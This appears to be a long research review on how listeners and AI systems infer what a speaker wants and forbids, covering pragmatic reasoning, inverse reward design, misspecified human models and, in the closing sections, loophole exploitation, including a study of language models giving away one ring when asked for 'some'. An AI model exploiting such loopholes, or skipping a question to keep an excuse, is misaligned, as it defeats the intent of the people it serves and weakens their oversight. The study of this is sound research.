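Sumers and colleagues tested the model by asking people to play the guide. They recruited 119 participants, taught them the values of the features, and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, giving 2,772 utterances in total. Every tourist was about to visit one patch that the participant could see. Some would then visit one or three more patches that the participant couldn't see, so the horizon was 1, 2 or 4. Participants chose from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and they never found out what the tourists picked.

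People responded to the horizon much as the model predicts, favouring instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when there were more to come. Nearly everyone used both.

The researchers then gave the utterances to several model listeners. They measured the average reward each listener would earn across all possible patches; one that knew the true values would earn 1.75. They also let each listener keep learning by trial and error and totaled its regret over 25 choices.

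| Listener | Average future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | not measured | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it, at least for future reward. The difference was only about 0.01 but statistically significant. This suggests that participants didn't always plan for the number of patches on the itinerary. The listener that assumed a horizon of 4 beat the literal listener here, whereas in the simulation, assuming too long a horizon was worse than assuming none. But these averages combine all three itineraries, and only about a third of the tourists were visiting a single patch.

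Nearly all the benefit came from instructions. Pragmatic reasoning raised the average future reward by about 0.42 for the 1,203 instructions but lowered it by about 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions. A pragmatic tourist who hears "take the spotted red one" infers something about spots and about red that applies in any patch, while a literal tourist learns nothing about patches where that kind is missing.

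Literal obedience also goes wrong when an instruction was meant for only one patch. Of the instructions that participants gave, 57% named a mushroom that was not the best of the nine kinds, usually because the best kind wasn't in the patch. A tourist who literally obeys an instruction to take solid green mushrooms keeps taking them even after finding out that spotted green ones are probably better, although the guide only meant that solid green was the best choice in that patch.

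The small loss on descriptions comes from a false assumption about honesty. The model's guide cares about the tourist's reward but not about the truth, so she has a reason to exaggerate. If a patch has one spotted mushroom, a literal tourist picks it about 91% of the time when he hears that spots are worth 1, because the model makes his choices slightly unreliable, and more than 99% of the time when he hears that they are worth 2. The pragmatic listener allows for exaggeration and treats "spots are worth 1" as compatible with quite different values. But participants almost always chose the true statement, even when a false one would have earned the tourist more.

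Exaggeration helps less when the speaker has more situations in mind. In the 2021 paper's simulations, a speaker who tried to maximise reward told the truth only 36% of the time, and the listener earned 1.28 in the situation at hand, compared with 0.54 when the speaker cared only about accurate beliefs. Across all situations, however, the exaggerating speaker's listener averaged 0.52, slightly less than the truthful speaker's listener. Sumers and colleagues also found that reward-seeking speakers became more truthful when they considered a wider range of options.

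*Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports later experiments which found that people care about both truth and usefulness, and trade one off against the other when they conflict. A listener should therefore trust a description more than the 2022 model does. If a dispatcher says that gardens are out of bounds, the courier can usually assume that they are, rather than that she is exaggerating to influence what he does today.

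None of this tests inferences about forbidden means. The menus included warnings, such as a negative value for blue, but every feature was familiar to the guide and visible to the tourist. The guide also had nothing at stake except the tourist's success. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) uses the same speaker model in a theory of explanation and also assumes that the speaker talks only to be useful to the listener. A dispatcher gives orders for her own purposes, so the same mathematics applies only if the courier adopts her reward as his own.

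### The route she meant and the routes she would accept

Some instruction-following systems try to work out which route the speaker was describing rather than what she values. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) trained neural networks on directions written by people, such as "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". Given that direction, the basic listener walked as far as a sofa, since that longer path also passes two objects. The pragmatic listener scored each possible path by how likely a speaker was to describe it in those words. It stopped earlier, because someone who meant the longer path would more naturally have said "go to the sofa". Pragmatic reasoning improved accuracy in most of the four domains tested, by up to 10%.

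The courier could use the same argument about the garden. If the dispatcher had meant him to cut through it, she would surely have mentioned it, so it isn't the route she had in mind. That conclusion is sound even if she never thought of the garden, but it doesn't show that she would object. A bypass that opened this morning wouldn't be the route she had in mind either, yet she would probably be delighted if he took it. To work out that she would object to the garden but not the bypass, the courier has to know something about what she values.

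### Preferences in the choice of phrase

In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) infer what people value from how they phrase requests. Suppose a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be the most expensive on offer. Her choice alone might suggest that she likes JetBlue or that she likes expensive flights. But she could have asked for "the expensive flight" and didn't, so she probably cared about the airline and may still prefer cheap flights when other things are equal.

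Their model assumes that, for each request, the speaker chooses her words either to get the best of the flights on offer or to describe her preferences in general. They call the probability that she does the first her nearsightedness, and set it at one half. Nearsightedness plays much the same role as the horizon, but the model doesn't infer it from the request.

To test the model, they paired people online to play a booking game. The customer had secret preferences over eight flight features, and the assistant had to learn them over six rounds with three flights in each. The customer always described the best flight in the first round. After that, the assistant could guess or ask for another description. The games produced 2,568 requests, including "i like the flight that is $64" and "anything but american".

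The researchers measured how often they could use the inferred preferences to predict the right flight in new sets of three, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The full model scored 59.1%. A version that learned only from the flights people asked for scored 52.8%, and one that used only the descriptions of preferences scored 57.8%. Knowing three of the eight preferences perfectly and nothing about the rest would give 60.2%. The test used the games in which the players had communicated best, so the scores might be lower for ordinary customers.

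The descriptions helped most at the start, when people mentioned the things they felt most strongly about. The choice of flight became more useful over several rounds, because each choice gives information about every feature, including ones the customer never mentions. If the model could have switched to whichever source of evidence worked better in each round, its accuracy would have risen to 62.9%. This suggests that Lin and colleagues could improve the model by having it infer nearsightedness for each request. That is difficult because "i like the cheap jetblue flight" might express a general liking for JetBlue or just identify a flight.

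The flight game tests unstated preferences, which is closer to the courier's problem than a test of ambiguous words would be, but it doesn't test forbidden means. The customer and the assistant see the same flights, described by the same eight features, and a bad choice is only a flight the customer likes less. The model doesn't cover a booking made with her employer's credit card without asking.

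Later systems turn words into rewards in different ways. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a person can correct a machine physically while telling it what is wrong. One language model identifies which features the remark is about, and another estimates how their weights should change. The system combines these estimates with the physical correction in a single Bayesian update. Because its list of features is fixed, it can't represent an objection to something outside that list. *RDA* uses the instruction only as the standard for scoring behaviour, not as evidence of a hidden reward, so an objection the person left out counts only if the scorer reads it into the instruction.

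### Combining words with actions

Instructions often make sense only in light of what the speaker is doing. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that interprets a person's instructions and actions together. In one household example, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that three of each are needed.

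CLIPS models a person who has a goal and a joint plan for reaching it, with one part for her and one for the assistant. She carries out her part and sometimes speaks. When she speaks, she picks a few important actions from the plan at random and puts them into a short command. A language model estimates how likely she would be to express a given command in the words she used. CLIPS adds up these probabilities over all the commands she could have meant to get the likelihood of her words under each plan. Combining this with the likelihood of her actions gives a posterior over her goals.

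CLIPS leaves its own actions out of this calculation. If it treated them as part of her plan, it might conclude, before it had moved, that she had chosen a goal she needed no help with.

It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals the person might have. This can make it careful without planning for the worst case. In one puzzle with two red doors, she asks it to unlock a red door, and it unlocks the one that leads to both gems she might want. It also does more than she literally asks when the plan requires it. When she asks for one red key but needs two to reach her gem, it fetches both.

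Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 of these puzzles with doors, keys and gems, and on 25 simulated household tasks. In the puzzles, it assigned an average probability of 0.74 to the person's true goal, compared with 0.55 when it used only her words and 0.31 when it used only her actions. One hundred human participants, who each judged 15 puzzles, averaged 0.67, and their judgements correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93. CLIPS was right about 97% of the keys and doors it chose to deal with, compared with 65% for the better of two assistants that took the instruction literally. GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from 2023, did worst, but its result is weak evidence about current models.

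These problems test whether the assistant can resolve ambiguous goals and references, not whether it can infer which means are forbidden. The assistant must work out which gem the person wants or which key she is talking about, and the puzzles contain no door she would rather keep shut. The model's speaker chooses at random which actions to mention, so leaving an action out is only weak evidence about that action. In every command, the person asks the assistant to do something, such as hand over a key, and never to refrain from doing something.

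Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the assistant could be uncertain about what each action costs the person as well as about her goal. CLIPS could then account for the chance that opening a certain door would upset her. But it would still minimise the average cost, as Alice's robot did when it drove over the lava, so a small chance of upsetting her might not outweigh a much shorter route. If she had never thought about that door, CLIPS would have only its prior to rely on.

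## When the model of the speaker is wrong

Both kinds of model depend on what the listener assumes about the speaker. Alice's robot needs to know what she tested, the courier needs to know what else the dispatcher might have said, and both need some idea of the mistakes people make. In practice they have to guess, and although some wrong guesses are harmless, others reverse the listener's conclusion about what the request forbids.

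### What the designer tested

Suppose the robot has a record showing that Alice's training map had a lava shortcut like the one the robot faces now, which saves 2 points. As before, the robot starts by treating lava weights of −10, 0 and +5 as equally likely. Alice could have written any of the three but wrote 0, and β is 2.

With a zero for lava, the robot would have taken that shortcut in training. If lava were worth −10 to Alice, the zero would have cost her 8 points, which she could have avoided by writing −10. The probability that she would still write 0 is

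$$P(\tilde w = 0 \mid w^* = -10) = \frac{e^{-16}}{1 + 2e^{-16}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-7}.$$

The 1 in the denominator comes from the proxy that sends the robot around the lava, and the other two terms come from the proxies that send it across. If lava is worth 0 or +5 to the designer, she writes a proxy reward of 0 for it about half the time.

| True weight on lava | Posterior, no lava in training | Posterior, lava shortcut in training |
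|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1/3 | about 1 in 8.8 million |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.498 |
| +5 | 1/3 | 0.502 |

Depending on what the robot believes about her tests, it can therefore treat her silence about a hazard as no evidence or as near-certain permission. Risk-averse planning doesn't help, because even a set of ten thousand samples from this posterior has only about a 0.1% chance of including a weight of −10.

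Such a record could easily be wrong. Alice might have had the map in her files without ever running it, or the lava might have been in a corner that the robot never reached while she was watching. The opposite mistake does less harm. A cautious robot that doesn't know about a test on lava keeps its prior and goes round the lava, which loses 2 points if Alice is indifferent to it.

The best remedy is probably to make the robot unsure about the record too. If it allows a 1% chance that the training map had no lava, the probability it assigns to −10 rises to about one in 300, and a planner that draws a thousand samples will usually draw it at least once. The mushroom tourist benefited in the same way from inferring the guide's horizon instead of assuming one. But somebody has to choose the 1%, and the probability of −10 will be roughly a third of whatever they choose.

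Another remedy relies less on knowing what the designer tested. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a system that trains a policy on the written proxy and asks a person to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. The system then changes the proxy only where the proxy wrongly gave a high reward. Alice could object when she saw the robot drive through lava, but only if it came across lava while she was still giving feedback.

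A robot can also know about every hazard and still be slightly wrong about how the environment works. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of error for agents that infer rewards from behaviour, as inverse reward design does when it uses imagined demonstrations. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are nearly unrelated. They proved that if the agent's assumed transition probabilities differ at all from the real ones, nothing guarantees an error below 0.5. The same is true if the agent assumes the wrong discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

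For example, suppose an agent believes that a ferry is equally likely to land at the north or south quay. If that were true, a passenger for whom north is worth +1,000 and south −1,000 would value the trip at zero, and so would a passenger who doesn't care where it lands. The agent therefore can't tell them apart by watching whether they board. But if the ferry really lands at the north quay 51% of the time, the first passenger values the trip at 20, while the second still values it at zero. The proof concerns only guarantees, and doesn't show how often a small mistake about the environment leads to a large error in practice.

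Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too proved a negative result: a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model can still lead an agent to a very wrong reward. But to construct such a person, they had to change the probabilities of exactly the actions that the agent observed, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under a further assumption, they showed that the expected squared error in the inferred weights is at most

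$$\frac{2}{c} \times \text{(average divergence between real and assumed behaviour)}.$$

The number $c$ measures how sharply the evidence distinguishes one set of weights from another. If $c$ is above zero, a better model of people gives a tighter limit on the error. This assumption roughly means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. In tests on grid worlds and a moon-landing game, including some with human data, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

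Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is hard to interpret, and that Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best. The second assumption fails if training included no lava, because every lava weight then fits equally well. Then $c$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. So the bound helps with grass, which Alice's tests covered, but not with a means she didn't anticipate.

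*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows that if a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective, the reward an agent learns still transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator does. This result requires a single reward, close to the true one, that explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. But Alice's proxy is only known to be close to her true reward where there is no lava.

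### What else the person could have chosen

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot watching someone buy peanuts. The shop has two packets, but the shopper notices only the expensive one with flashy packaging. If the robot assumes that the shopper saw both, it concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

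They sorted such mistakes by how the robot's assumed options differed from the real ones and whether the best option was really open to the person. They simulated people demonstrating routes through four grid worlds with lava, using randomly chosen sets of possible routes. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knows the real options, so a negative figure means the mistake helped.

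| Options the robot assumes | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some real ones and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and some extra | No | 0.23 |
| Some real ones and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, because the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In such a case, the person has only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the worse route and wrongly assumes that the person could have taken several better ones. To the robot, the person seems to have chosen the route that was longest and had the most lava, so it concludes that they like long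 routes and lava.

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns any loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped.

Real mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as where something ends. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It assumed the person had rejected that route, so it learned a badly wrong reward.

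If a person does something the robot thought impossible, the robot can detect that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on a safe policy. It cannot detect the error this way when a person overlooks an option, because the person still chooses something the robot considered possible. The shopper's packet was on the robot's list, and so is the road that the dispatcher chooses when he or she overlooks the garden.

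The same oversight can look like a prohibition or a permission depending on what the courier observes. Suppose the dispatcher walks to the depot herself and takes the road because she never noticed the garden. Cutting through the garden would be worth 2 more to her than the road if she doesn't mind about gardens and 2 less if she does. With β at 1 and even odds to begin with, a courier who sees her take the road and wrongly assumes she considered the garden becomes 88% sure she minds. If she had only told him to go to the depot, and he wrongly assumed she had considered adding "by road only", his probability that she minds would have fallen to a third. He should have stayed at even odds in both cases, because she hadn't noticed the garden.

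Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming a large set of options, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. That seems sensible for demonstrations, but less clearly so for instructions, where the symmetry problem means an extra alternative can shift the inference in either direction.

### Whether the person is teaching

People may behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows pavement is fine and watches a person to find out whether grass is too. If grass is fine, a person who is just walking somewhere is equally likely to take either, while a person who is teaching the robot would deliberately walk on the grass.

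Now the person walks on the pavement. If the robot started with even odds that grass is off limits and assumes the person wasn't teaching, it raises that probability to two-thirds. If it assumes they were teaching, it becomes certain, because a teacher would have shown it that grass was fine if it were. A robot that wrongly assumes teaching therefore treats grass as prohibited just because the person didn't walk on it.

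Milli and Dragan use the name "literal robot" for a robot that doesn't assume the person is teaching it. The name is misleading here because, unlike the literal listener in the speech act models, this robot reasons about why the person acted as they did. It uses Bayes' rule to infer what they want, and leaves out only the possibility that they were acting to teach it.

Write $H_0$ for a person who simply does the task and $H_1$ for one who teaches. The robots $R_0$ and $R_1$ assume the first and second kind of person respectively. If the person and the robot share a payoff $U$, then

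$$U(H_0,R_1) \;\le\; U(H_0,R_0) \;\le\; U(H_1,R_0) \;\le\; U(H_1,R_1).$$

The proof takes three steps, working from right to left:

1. $R_1$ is by definition the best response to a person who teaches, so with that person it does at least as well as $R_0$.
2. A person teaches in order to help $R_0$, so $R_0$ does at least as well with them as with somebody who doesn't teach.
3. $R_0$ is the best response to a person who doesn't teach, so with that person it does at least as well as $R_1$.

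The middle step requires only that teaching doesn't make things worse, so it can hold even when the person is quite irrational. Mistaking a teacher for someone doing the task is therefore never worse than the reverse mistake.

The ranking doesn't settle which robot to build, because it gives the order of the payoffs but not the gaps between them. If the four payoffs were 48, 49, 50 and 100, a robot that assumes the person is teaching would gain 50 when that assumption is right and lose only 1 when it is wrong. The theorem is a reason to choose $R_0$ only for a builder who cares most about the worst case.

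Evidence from people gives less support for assuming that a demonstrator is teaching. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which participants crossed a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, so the robot had eight possible reward functions to choose from. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route and then play on another grid, and that the learner's points would be added to their own.

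As the theorem predicts, the robot that wrongly assumed teaching was less accurate than the one that wrongly assumed no teaching. More surprisingly, the robot that didn't assume teaching was slightly more accurate even when people were trying to teach, though not significantly so.

Some of the participants who were meant to teach may not have taught much. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the ordinary model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the accuracy of the robot that didn't assume it hardly changed. But the robot that assumed teaching was still more accurate in the simulation, so the real participants must have departed from the teaching model in other ways too.

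A model that predicted people better didn't help either. Milli and Dragan explain why with a small example in which a person wants one of two things and can take one of three actions. Two of the actions each give away what the person wants, and the third is ambiguous. The model that is better at predicting the actions makes the recorded behaviour four times as probable as its rival does, mainly because it knows how often people take one of the revealing actions. The rival has more accurate odds for the ambiguous action, which is the only one where a robot needs help. It therefore gives a higher probability to what people really wanted, 0.148 against 0.125. (The paper prints a lower figure for the rival, but its own tables give 0.148.)

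This gives the courier a reason not to infer too much from routes the dispatcher didn't take. Even people with a reason to teach do it unevenly, and a dispatcher who is just walking to the depot probably isn't teaching at all.

### What she could want and how she goes wrong

The robot's prior also has to include something close to the true reward, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn. Suppose Alice doesn't mind the robot crossing dry grass, but minds a lot when the grass is wet, because the wheels leave ruts. All her tests were on dry days, and the robot has a feature for grass but none for wetness, so it becomes almost certain that she doesn't mind it crossing grass.

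When it rains, the robot's safeguards don't help, because every reward function it still considers plausible allows it to go on the lawn. It therefore sees no reason to avoid the lawn or ask about it.

Giving the robot more features, like the 50 raw numbers for each square in Lavaland, is the obvious reply, but it also increases the number of features that training leaves untested. A cautious robot will then detect possible risks nearly everywhere.

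Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their error model implicitly assumes, for example, that a designer's errors are independent. Suppose Alice dislikes grass but has misread the software and thinks that positive numbers are penalties. In the simple grass world, one such proxy leads the robot to assign an 88% probability to her liking grass. If she writes proxies for three environments and the robot treats them as independent, that probability rises to 99.8%. All three proxies reflect the same mistake, so the second and third should have added almost no evidence.

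Many design errors probably repeat like this. Liu and colleagues mention that Pan and colleagues divide them into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. Roughly, the designer gives the right features the wrong weights, measures a stand-in for what matters, or measures what matters over too small an area or too short a time. None of these is likely to vary at random from one environment to the next.

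The usual error model can reasonably be defended as a starting point. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* derives it from the assumption that a person's choices are on average within some margin of the best one. Among the models that fit this assumption, the exponential rule with β adds the least further information. Getting β wrong may also not matter much, because β and the reward weights appear in the formula only as a product. As *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out, a person who is more or less random than the agent assumes looks like someone with a scaled-down or scaled-up reward.

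Systematic mistakes do more damage. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a robot that modelled each person's bias with one that applied the standard β model to everyone. Using the wrong model hurt inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A robot that models the person as noisy but far-sighted wrongly infers that the distant reward can't be much better, while a robot that models how far the person can see avoids this mistake.

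Designers also learn as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person whose choices improve as they learn how to act. In general, an observer can learn only which action the person prefers in each state. Assuming the β model allows much more precise conclusions, but the person would fit that model exactly only if they already knew how good every action is.

Recent work mostly tries to make β more flexible. Much of it concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, describes models in which β varies by person or context. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also adjusts β for each response a person judges, since some responses are more likely to trigger a bias.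 A similar change to inverse reward design would let the robot rely more on Alice's weight for grass than on her weight for something she finds confusing.

A more flexible β doesn't help when the "speaker" is several people who want different things. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an observer can't tell what types of people are in the group from comparisons between two options, and needs rankings of at least three. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a population in which 70% slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer another. A method that fits a single reward function to everybody's choices picks the first option, however much the minority dislikes it. If several dispatchers share the courier, such a method could likewise ignore the one who would be furious about the garden.

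### Telling wants from irrationality

Each of these models fixes in advance how people's wants lead to their behaviour. It would be better to learn both the wants and how they lead to behaviour from observation, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. So even an observer who knew what someone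 would do in every situation could not rule out any reward function.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They argue that some of the simplest explanations of human behaviour are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
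- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

A program for any of these needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions. A sensible account of a person's wants and biases must also include many more details, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate or wine.

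Every sensible explanation of a person's choices has a reversed version, in which the person wants the opposite and plans to get as little of it as possible. In inverse reward design, reversing the explanation changes the signs of both β and the reward weights, which leaves their product the same. In the grass example, the robot assigned an 88% probability to Alice disliking grass. If its prior had made β equally likely to be 2 or −2, that probability would have been 50%, however many more proxies it received.

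We can easily rule out the reversed version by assuming that β is positive, as everybody does. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, one that observation can't supply. They think people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. But a positive β is only the easiest of them. If the dispatcher always takes the road, we can't tell from her walking whether she respects the garden or just walks that way out of habit and would be glad to hear of a short cut.

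The argument about simplicity is weaker than the rest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present part of it as a conjecture. If human behaviour comes from something like wants and a planning process, the sensible explanation might also be the shortest. A similar argument would seem to show that nobody could infer the laws of physics from events, since "these events happen" is a short addition to a list of events. Still, the reversed explanation is only a few symbols longer than the sensible one, so simplicity would favour the sensible one only weakly.

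*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system to infer reward directly from behaviour, using tasks where the reward is already known or somebody can label it. The system can then learn how people typically fall short without a theory of why they do. The normative assumptions are now in the labels, and the system still has to generalise from the labelled tasks to those where nobody knows the reward.

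All these approaches assume there is a true reward to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people's answers to comparison questions sometimes reflect a stable preference, sometimes a weak one that the question helps to form, and sometimes no preference at all. This is a problem for a robot that deals with lava by asking Alice. If she has never thought about lava, she may make up her answer on the spot, and a robot that attributes all her errors to β will treat it as a report of something she already wanted. The dispatcher can probably answer a question about the garden easily because she already has views about trespassing, but if the courier asks about something unlike anything she has dealt with before, she may have no preference until he asks.

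## When the listener does not share the speaker's aims

So far the courier has had no aims of his own. He tries to work out what the dispatcher wants and then does it, and Alice's robot does the same with Alice's reward. Both kinds of model assume that the listener shares the speaker's aims. A listener who doesn't share them can work out exactly what a request forbids and do it anyway.

*Loopholes* (Bridgers, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Russian revolution of 1917. Officers ordered a Cossack cavalry unit to block a march by mill-workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses across the road, then kept still while the marchers ducked underneath. They had done what they were told, but they knew it wasn't what the officers wanted. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Parece and colleagues, 2023) defines exploiting a loophole as understanding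 what somebody means but choosing to act on a different interpretation.

### The cost of refusing

A listener who doesn't care what the speaker wants could just refuse. Qian, Bridgers and colleagues (2024), in *Ambivalence by design*, explain loopholes by the social cost of doing so. The listener in their model weighs his own utility against the speaker's, and subtracts the penalty he expects for seeming uncooperative. To estimate that penalty, he imagines a naive observer who sees what he did and tries to infer whether he meant to cooperate. A simplified version of the idea is

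$$U_L(a) = R_L(a) + \lambda R_S(a) - c\,P_{\text{obs}}(\text{uncooperative} \mid a).$$

Here $R_L$ and $R_S$ are what action $a$ is worth to the listener and the speaker, λ is how much the listener cares about the speaker's interests, and $c$ is the penalty for being thought uncooperative. The last factor is the probability the observer assigns, after seeing the action, to the listener having been uncooperative.

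Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dispatcher has ten parcels and tells the courier to "take some of these", meaning about half. Each parcel takes him one point of effort, and λ is zero. The observer starts with even odds that he is cooperative. A cooperative courier would take five parcels 80% of the time and one parcel 20% of the time, having misunderstood. An uncooperative courier would be equally likely to take one or none. An observer who sees him take one parcel gives a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 71%, that he was uncooperative. If he takes none, the observer is certain that he was uncooperative.

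| Cost of seeming uncooperative ($c$) | Takes five | Takes one | Takes none | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5 | −2.4 | −2 | Refuse |
| 4 | −5 | −3.9 | −4 | Use the loophole |
| 10 | −5 | −8.1 | −10 | Comply |

The loophole is the best choice only when $c$ is between 3.5 and 5.6. The range widens if misunderstanding is more plausible. If cooperative couriers took a single parcel half the time, it would run from 2 to 8. If nobody could misunderstand the request, using the loophole would bring the same penalty as refusing, and the courier would still have a parcel to carry, so he would never use it.

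The courier's own attitude matters too. If each parcel is worth 2 points to the dispatcher and λ is above one half, the courier will take five even without the threat of a penalty. The models in the earlier sections assume that λ is high enough that the listener's own interests never matter.

Qian and colleagues report that their model reproduces patterns in earlier data and that its new predictions fitted people's responses in further studies. *Loopholes* reports similar findings. People expected listeners to exploit loopholes most when the listeners' goals conflicted with the speaker's and refusing would have bad consequences. They also reported that loopholes were most common when the listener was the speaker's equal or subordinate, for whom refusing is presumably riskier than it is for a boss.

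### Understanding the request first

The courier can exploit "some" only if he knows the dispatcher meant about five. Otherwise he wouldn't see that her request conflicts with what he wants, and he couldn't predict how taking one parcel would look. A courier who honestly thought one was enough would behave the same way, but he would be making a mistake.

Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, sketched how the rational speech act model could be extended to listeners who do not share the speaker's aims. The listener first infers the speaker's goal in the usual way and plans how to meet it. If that plan turns out to be bad for him, he reweights the other possible interpretations by how useful they are to him. He therefore needs pragmatic inference as much to evade a request as to fulfil it.

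The looping boat in CoastRunners reached a similar result without representing that anyone wanted it to finish the race. Bridgers and colleagues warn against reading intent into such cases. They say the machines of the time did not misunderstand on purpose, just as a falling bridge is not lazy.

Children start using loopholes at about the age when they get better at working out what people mean. Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 parents about 425 children between 3 and 18. Parents said 60% of the children used loopholes or had in the past, typically starting at five or six and using them most at seven or eight. One child who was told to stop jumping on a couch moved to the other couch. Some parents reported loopholes at age two, but the researchers think those children had probably just misunderstood.

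In a pilot study with 20 children aged 4 to 10, some of the older children could explain how loopholes work. One said that a girl in a story was doing "what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant". *Learning Loopholes* reports four studies with 733 participants, which found that children start using loopholes at around five or six. Children between five and ten expected other children to use loopholes more when goals conflicted, and they became better at inventing loopholes as they got older.

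### Loopholes and open refusal

People seem to think that loopholes bring less trouble than refusing. Bridgers and colleagues asked 55 adults to judge stories in which a child obeyed a parent, refused or found a loophole. On a scale from 0 to 3, the adults expected loopholes to cause about 0.65 points less trouble than refusals, and they thought the parent would find them funnier. The children in the pilot also expected less trouble from loopholes, by 0.61 points in the younger half and 1.16 in the older half, though with so few children the evidence for an effect of age is only suggestive.

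Loopholes bring little or no less trouble than refusal when the act itself is wrong. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Skirting the Sacred*, gave 360 adults either ordinary stories or stories with a moral violation. In one of the moral stories, Finn takes a package from a neighbour's porch and his friend tells him to put it back. Finn puts it back and takes a different package. On a scale from 0 to 10, people expected loopholes to cause 1.14 points less trouble than refusal in the ordinary stories. In the moral stories, the difference was 0.25 points and not statistically significant. A separate experiment with 150 people compared the two responses directly and found no sign that loopholes are worse than refusal in moral cases.

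This suggests that part of the penalty doesn't depend on whether the listener might have misunderstood. Finn's friend named only one package, but taking another is still theft.

Misunderstanding is an especially easy excuse when the listener uses a means that the speaker didn't anticipate. The courier may think it 80% likely that the dispatcher would mind him taking a short cut through the garden, but she never mentioned it, and an observer could easily believe that he saw nothing wrong with it. If he cares little about what she wants, he has a reason to take the short cut. He also has a reason not to ask her first, because she might explicitly say no, which would take away his excuse. Alice's robot, by contrast, gained by asking about lava because its goal was to do whatever suited Alice.

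### Language models with conflicting instructions

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, put language models in a similar position. In one scenario, a model controls a stock of objects, such as gold rings, and is instructed to keep as many as possible but to give them away when asked. A user then asks for "some" of them. The model can exploit a loophole by giving only one ring, although the user almost certainly wants more than one.

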